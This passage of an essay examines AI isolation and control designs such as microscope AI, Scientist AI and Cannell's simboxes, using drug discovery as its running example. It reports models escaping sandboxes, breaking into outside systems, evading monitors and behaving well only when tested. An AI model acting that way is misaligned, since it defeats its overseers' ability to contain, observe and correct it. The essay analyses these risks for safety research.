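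A laboratory could train a model to predict how fast a patient's lungs will scar, then inspect which genes its predictions depend on. The researchers might extract far more than 130 bits from the model, but it would not have selected any of that information to influence the reader. This holds only if the model merely predicts, so developers also have to use the inspection tools to check that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal.

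Hubinger isn't sure that this check makes sense even in theory. If a model can identify the best action for some agent, it probably has to search for that action, and then it is doing more than predicting. Even if predicting and searching are clearly different, a model could become deceptive before the tools reveal it. The design also gives up on AI that acts by itself, which he thinks may be its biggest disadvantage. But he expects the design to do well where people need to make a small number of very good decisions. Choosing a drug target is one such decision.

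In medicine, a factor that predicts an outcome well can also be a bad target for treatment. Before CAST, inspecting an accurate model of heart attack survivors would only have confirmed cardiologists' belief that extra heartbeats matter. Cardiologists needed to know what would happen if a drug suppressed those beats, which they could not have learned from data on untreated patients.

### Scientist AI

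Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also wants a system that understands the world without trying to change it, but he wants people to be able to ask it questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues list healthcare among the fields where the system could speed up research.

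Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant, Scientist AI's developers rely on the system's lack of goals to keep it safe, since it then has no purpose for using what it learns. It may therefore learn as much about people as the data allow, and it should even be able to predict how a deceptive agent would behave. For medicine, this removes the worst drawback of isolation, because a system that may read what patients say could help with depression and chronic pain as well as with scarred lungs.

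It could also help to choose experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives theory A of lung scarring a 60% chance of being true and theory B 40%. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. After a positive result, the probability of A would be

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

Another experiment would be positive 60% of the time under A and 50% under B, and a positive result would raise the probability of A only to 0.64. The researchers should run the first experiment, and they can work this out from the probabilities without a system that has goals.

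Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep an AI system from developing goals. They would use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on what the system does in the real world. They would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle for answers that nobody reads. Because the objective has a single best solution, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate. They think current systems, by contrast, tend to become more deceptive with more training.

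Hubinger raised his doubt about microscope AI five years earlier, but it applies to this design too. A doctor will want to know which treatment is most likely to help, and a system that can answer this for millions of possible molecules has to search through them somehow. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can do this without having goals of its own, but their paper is a research plan, so the argument has yet to be tested on a working system.

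People can also supply the goal. A hospital could write a short program that queries the system for the treatment most likely to lengthen a patient's life, orders that treatment, and repeats the process the next morning. The program and the system together would be an agent, even if the system had no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each proposed action and block any action above a limit. Somebody would still have to set that limit, and for a drug like dofetilide it would depend on how patients weigh the risks against the benefits.

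## Isolation as a stage before use

Chalmers would lower the barriers in stages once a system had behaved well, whereas limits on a system's answers stay in place for as long as anyone uses it. If his plan worked, isolation would only delay medical research. The plan depends on whether good behaviour in isolation reliably predicts good behaviour afterwards.

### Cannell's simulation sandboxes

Jacob Cannell set out a detailed plan of this kind in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a virtual world in which AI agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without finding out that it is a simulation. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most complex would resemble the world of *The Matrix*, usually with a fantasy setting.

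Cannell wants the agents to know nothing about our world. They start without any knowledge from the internet, and their worlds have magic instead of technology, so they never encounter the idea of a computer or a simulation. He argues that this makes even a potentially brilliant agent safe, because what a mind can do depends on what it had the chance to learn. For example, if Einstein had been raised in a village in 400 BC, he might have become another Plato, but he would more likely have been a farmer.

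The developers are looking for designs that produce intelligent agents who care about others. In one of Cannell's final tests, an agent gains enough magical power to rule its world. It can then sacrifice its own life to revive all the other agents, or keep its power permanently and leave them dead. Human judges score the choice and can search the agent's memories and thoughts.

The agent doesn't know that anyone is watching, and its training never uses the scores, so it can't learn what pleases the judges. This meets Kumar and Garrabrant's demand for an independent audit within a single simulation, but less well across many, because discarding low-scoring designs creates the same selection pressure as repeated debugging.

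An agent may also be kind for selfish reasons. If it believes that a god will judge it after death, its kindness is poor evidence of how it would act without that belief. Cannell therefore wants writers to invent worlds whose religions don't reward altruism, which he considers a larger challenge than preventing escape. He also suggests a check that doesn't rely on human judges, in which developers could copy the other agents out of several finished worlds and let them choose which winner's world to live in.

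Cannell is testing designs more than individual agents. Once a design has done well in many simboxes, developers train it again outside, on human knowledge, in what he calls the "final unboxed training run". If developing the system would have taken N training runs anyway, he thinks this approach could take as few as N + 1.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

That last run is a weak point because the agent used in a hospital has the same design as the agents that passed but is trained on different data. Cannell holds that training data largely determine what a mind becomes, which is why he trusts a simbox to keep its agents harmless. By the same reasoning, a design that produces kind agents in a world of villages and magic might not do so when trained on data from the internet.

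More tests help only up to a point. Suppose developers run a design through 300 simulated worlds and the winner never betrays the others. If the true rate of betrayal were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so they could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But this holds only for worlds like the ones they tested, and only if the runs are independent. Cannell expects the agents to share most of their skills and memories to save on hardware, so 300 runs might be worth far fewer. The whole exercise is closer to testing a drug on mice than to a clinical trial, since even a Phase I trial takes place in human bodies.

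A system that realises it is being tested could behave well only for the test. Cannell's agents should lack the concepts needed to realise this, but current language models have them. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. A medical system that learned from the internet could not take Cannell's tests as he intended, because it would already have read about simulations and how people test AI.

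Behaviour can also change as systems become more capable. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their environment. A newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Developers can't just train this persistence away, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle would be a poor researcher.

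A sympathetic reviewer of Cannell's plan doubted that developers could afford a simulation realistic enough to be a good test. A small village is probably enough to identify many kinds of psychopath, but it can't show how an agent will treat outsiders. An agent that grew up with few resources might also be less ambitious than it would be in our world. Making the simulated world look vast would make the test more informative, but it could also weaken the isolation, because the agent might try to use resources that the simulation can't supply and begin to suspect that its world is simulated.

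Cannell replied that the agents' minds use most of the computing power, and that video games already generate enormous worlds with little of it. He saw no reason why testing an agent's concern for others would require more realism than testing its intelligence. That may be true of a general disposition such as kindness, but medicine also calls for more specific habits, such as telling a frightened patient that a treatment will probably fail. It is hard to see how developers could test for those without realistic patients.

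The reviewer was fairly confident that researchers could keep such agents contained if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen once they weighed containment against other goals. By default, the reviewer expected failure, either because the method would need too much computing power to be competitive or because somebody would release an agent after too little testing.

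### What the agent must learn before it can do medicine

Designing a molecule requires knowledge of human biology rather than psychology, so a graduate of a simbox would arrive at a drug laboratory with the wrong knowledge. It would have grown up among other minds, because Cannell wants each agent to learn what others want and then adopt their goals as its own, so it would know a good deal of psychology. It would know no human biology, because its world has only approximate physics and runs partly on magic.

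The agent would have to learn chemistry and human biology to look for a lung drug. Planning a patient's treatment would also require it to learn the patient's language and what patients want. It might learn these quickly, since much of what it had learned about simulated minds would presumably apply to real ones. Medical writing also mentions computers, hospitals and the agent's makers, so the agent would find out about them too.

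The protection Cannell describes comes from the agent's ignorance of our world, and it ends at this point. After that, its makers must rely on the character they think they observed in the simulation. Cannell warns that nobody should share humanity's accumulated knowledge with an untested agent, so his plan depends on the tests.

The makers could delay showing the agent what patients say by starting with protein structures and tissue samples. They could then test it again and add patients' accounts only if the project needs them. A search for a molecule to block a known protein might never need them. A project on depression would need them almost immediately, and it would gain very little from the agent's years of isolation beyond what the tests had established.

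### Why results have to come back

Even an agent that had learned all of this would have to keep learning once it started work. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, raised a more general form of this objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He argued that intelligence can't arise in a closed system because it depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and action. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies rather than from a single isolated machine.

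This seems too strong as a claim about every kind of intelligence. AlphaFold learned from a fixed archive without acting on anything, AlphaGo Zero played only on a simulated board, and a simbox would give its agents plenty to interact with. But AlphaFold's archive came from decades of laboratory experiments, so people had already interacted with the world on its behalf. Nobody has yet done the experiments for a new drug, so someone has to do them and give the system the results.

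A simple search shows how much those results can be worth. Suppose that one of 1,024 doses is right, and that each test shows only whether the right dose is higher than the one tested. If the system sees each result before it chooses the next dose, it can halve the range every time, and ten tests are enough. If it has to choose all ten doses in advance, the best it can do is space them evenly, which leaves a range of about

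1,024 / 11 ≈ 93 doses

Real tests are noisier than this, but the gap is large, and closing it takes ten bits of feedback about a body.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment of this kind in February 2026, in which the language model GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared with the best previous method.

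The experiment used only one protein, and people still had to help with the laboratory work. GPT-5 also had access to the web and to relevant papers, so the 40% can't all be credited to feedback. But the robots' measurements were about chemistry, and a laboratory could give such results to an isolated system without teaching it much about people. Information about people is harder to keep out of clinical trial results.

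### Why developers connect systems to tools

GPT-5 could not have run a laboratory while isolated. Developers connect their models to search engines, programming environments and laboratory equipment because much of the work they want done depends on these tools. OpenAI (2025) said that combining reasoning with full access to tools had made its o3 and o4-mini models significantly stronger on academic tests. With a programming tool, o4-mini scored 99.5% on a well-known mathematics competition. OpenAI warned readers not to compare this score with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier.

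Cutting a whole research operation off from the internet is expensive too. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that physically disconnecting the company's data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. Adler was talking about AI companies, but a drug company that rents computing power in another country would face a similar choice.

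### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave OpenAI a strong reason to reconsider these connections. During a test that should have kept them in a sandbox, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its security requirements, and a significant number of tasks involving Astra, its most capable model, stayed on hold until staff could move them to environments that met those requirements. The company moved its safety research first.

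On 20 September, a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, well before December 2026.

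Training resumed under different conditions. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes an "offline world" made from a stored copy of the web. The models still have browsers and programming tools, but these work only inside the copy. OpenAI kept the ban on live internet access in training in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

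OpenAI had difficulty isolating its models partly because it needed to observe them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July the company kept a few connections for measurements, activity logs and authentication. It then had teams of its own agents attack the defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services and used them to gain limited internet access. Chalmers had argued that observing an AI lets information out, and at OpenAI some of the services used to observe the models also gave them a route to the internet.

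OpenAI says that it repaired the weaknesses, and that its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

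The offline world is a little like a simbox, because the models practise on a copy and can't affect the original. But Cannell would keep his agents ignorant of our world, whereas OpenAI's models can read a stored copy of a large part of the web. OpenAI's barrier is meant to stop the models from acting on outside systems. It doesn't limit what they learn about people, so it doesn't protect against a model that persuades its operators.

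A stored copy of the web is good enough for a medical researcher to read what scientists had published about scarred lungs before the copy was made, but it can't supply new laboratory measurements. Those have to come through a live connection or from a person who types them in, and typing would be slow for a project with 36,000 mixtures.

OpenAI now treats isolation as the first stage of a longer process. Its models start in sandboxes, then go to employees for practical work, and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because that is when it is least sure of a model's aims. As access widens, it relies more on those aims and on controls built into the surrounding system. OpenAI says the July break-in showed why nobody should rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models.

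The second stage already removes much of the isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same policy, says that employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages and code, which raises the risk. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would be fast enough to interrupt a long attack on a computer system, but of little use against a harmful drug design that researchers had already copied into their notes.

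The pause was short by the standards of medicine. Eleven days is about 3% of the 52 weeks for which patients will take rentosertib in its Phase III trial. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, but development continued. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much better those models would have been, or how much sooner they would have been ready, with live internet access in training.

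A drug laboratory could probably isolate the system in a similar way at the start of a project, while it is reading papers and designing molecules. Later the laboratory has less choice about when to end the isolation. Trial results arrive over months or years, and the system needs them while it is still working on the drug, whether or not anyone has become more confident about its aims.
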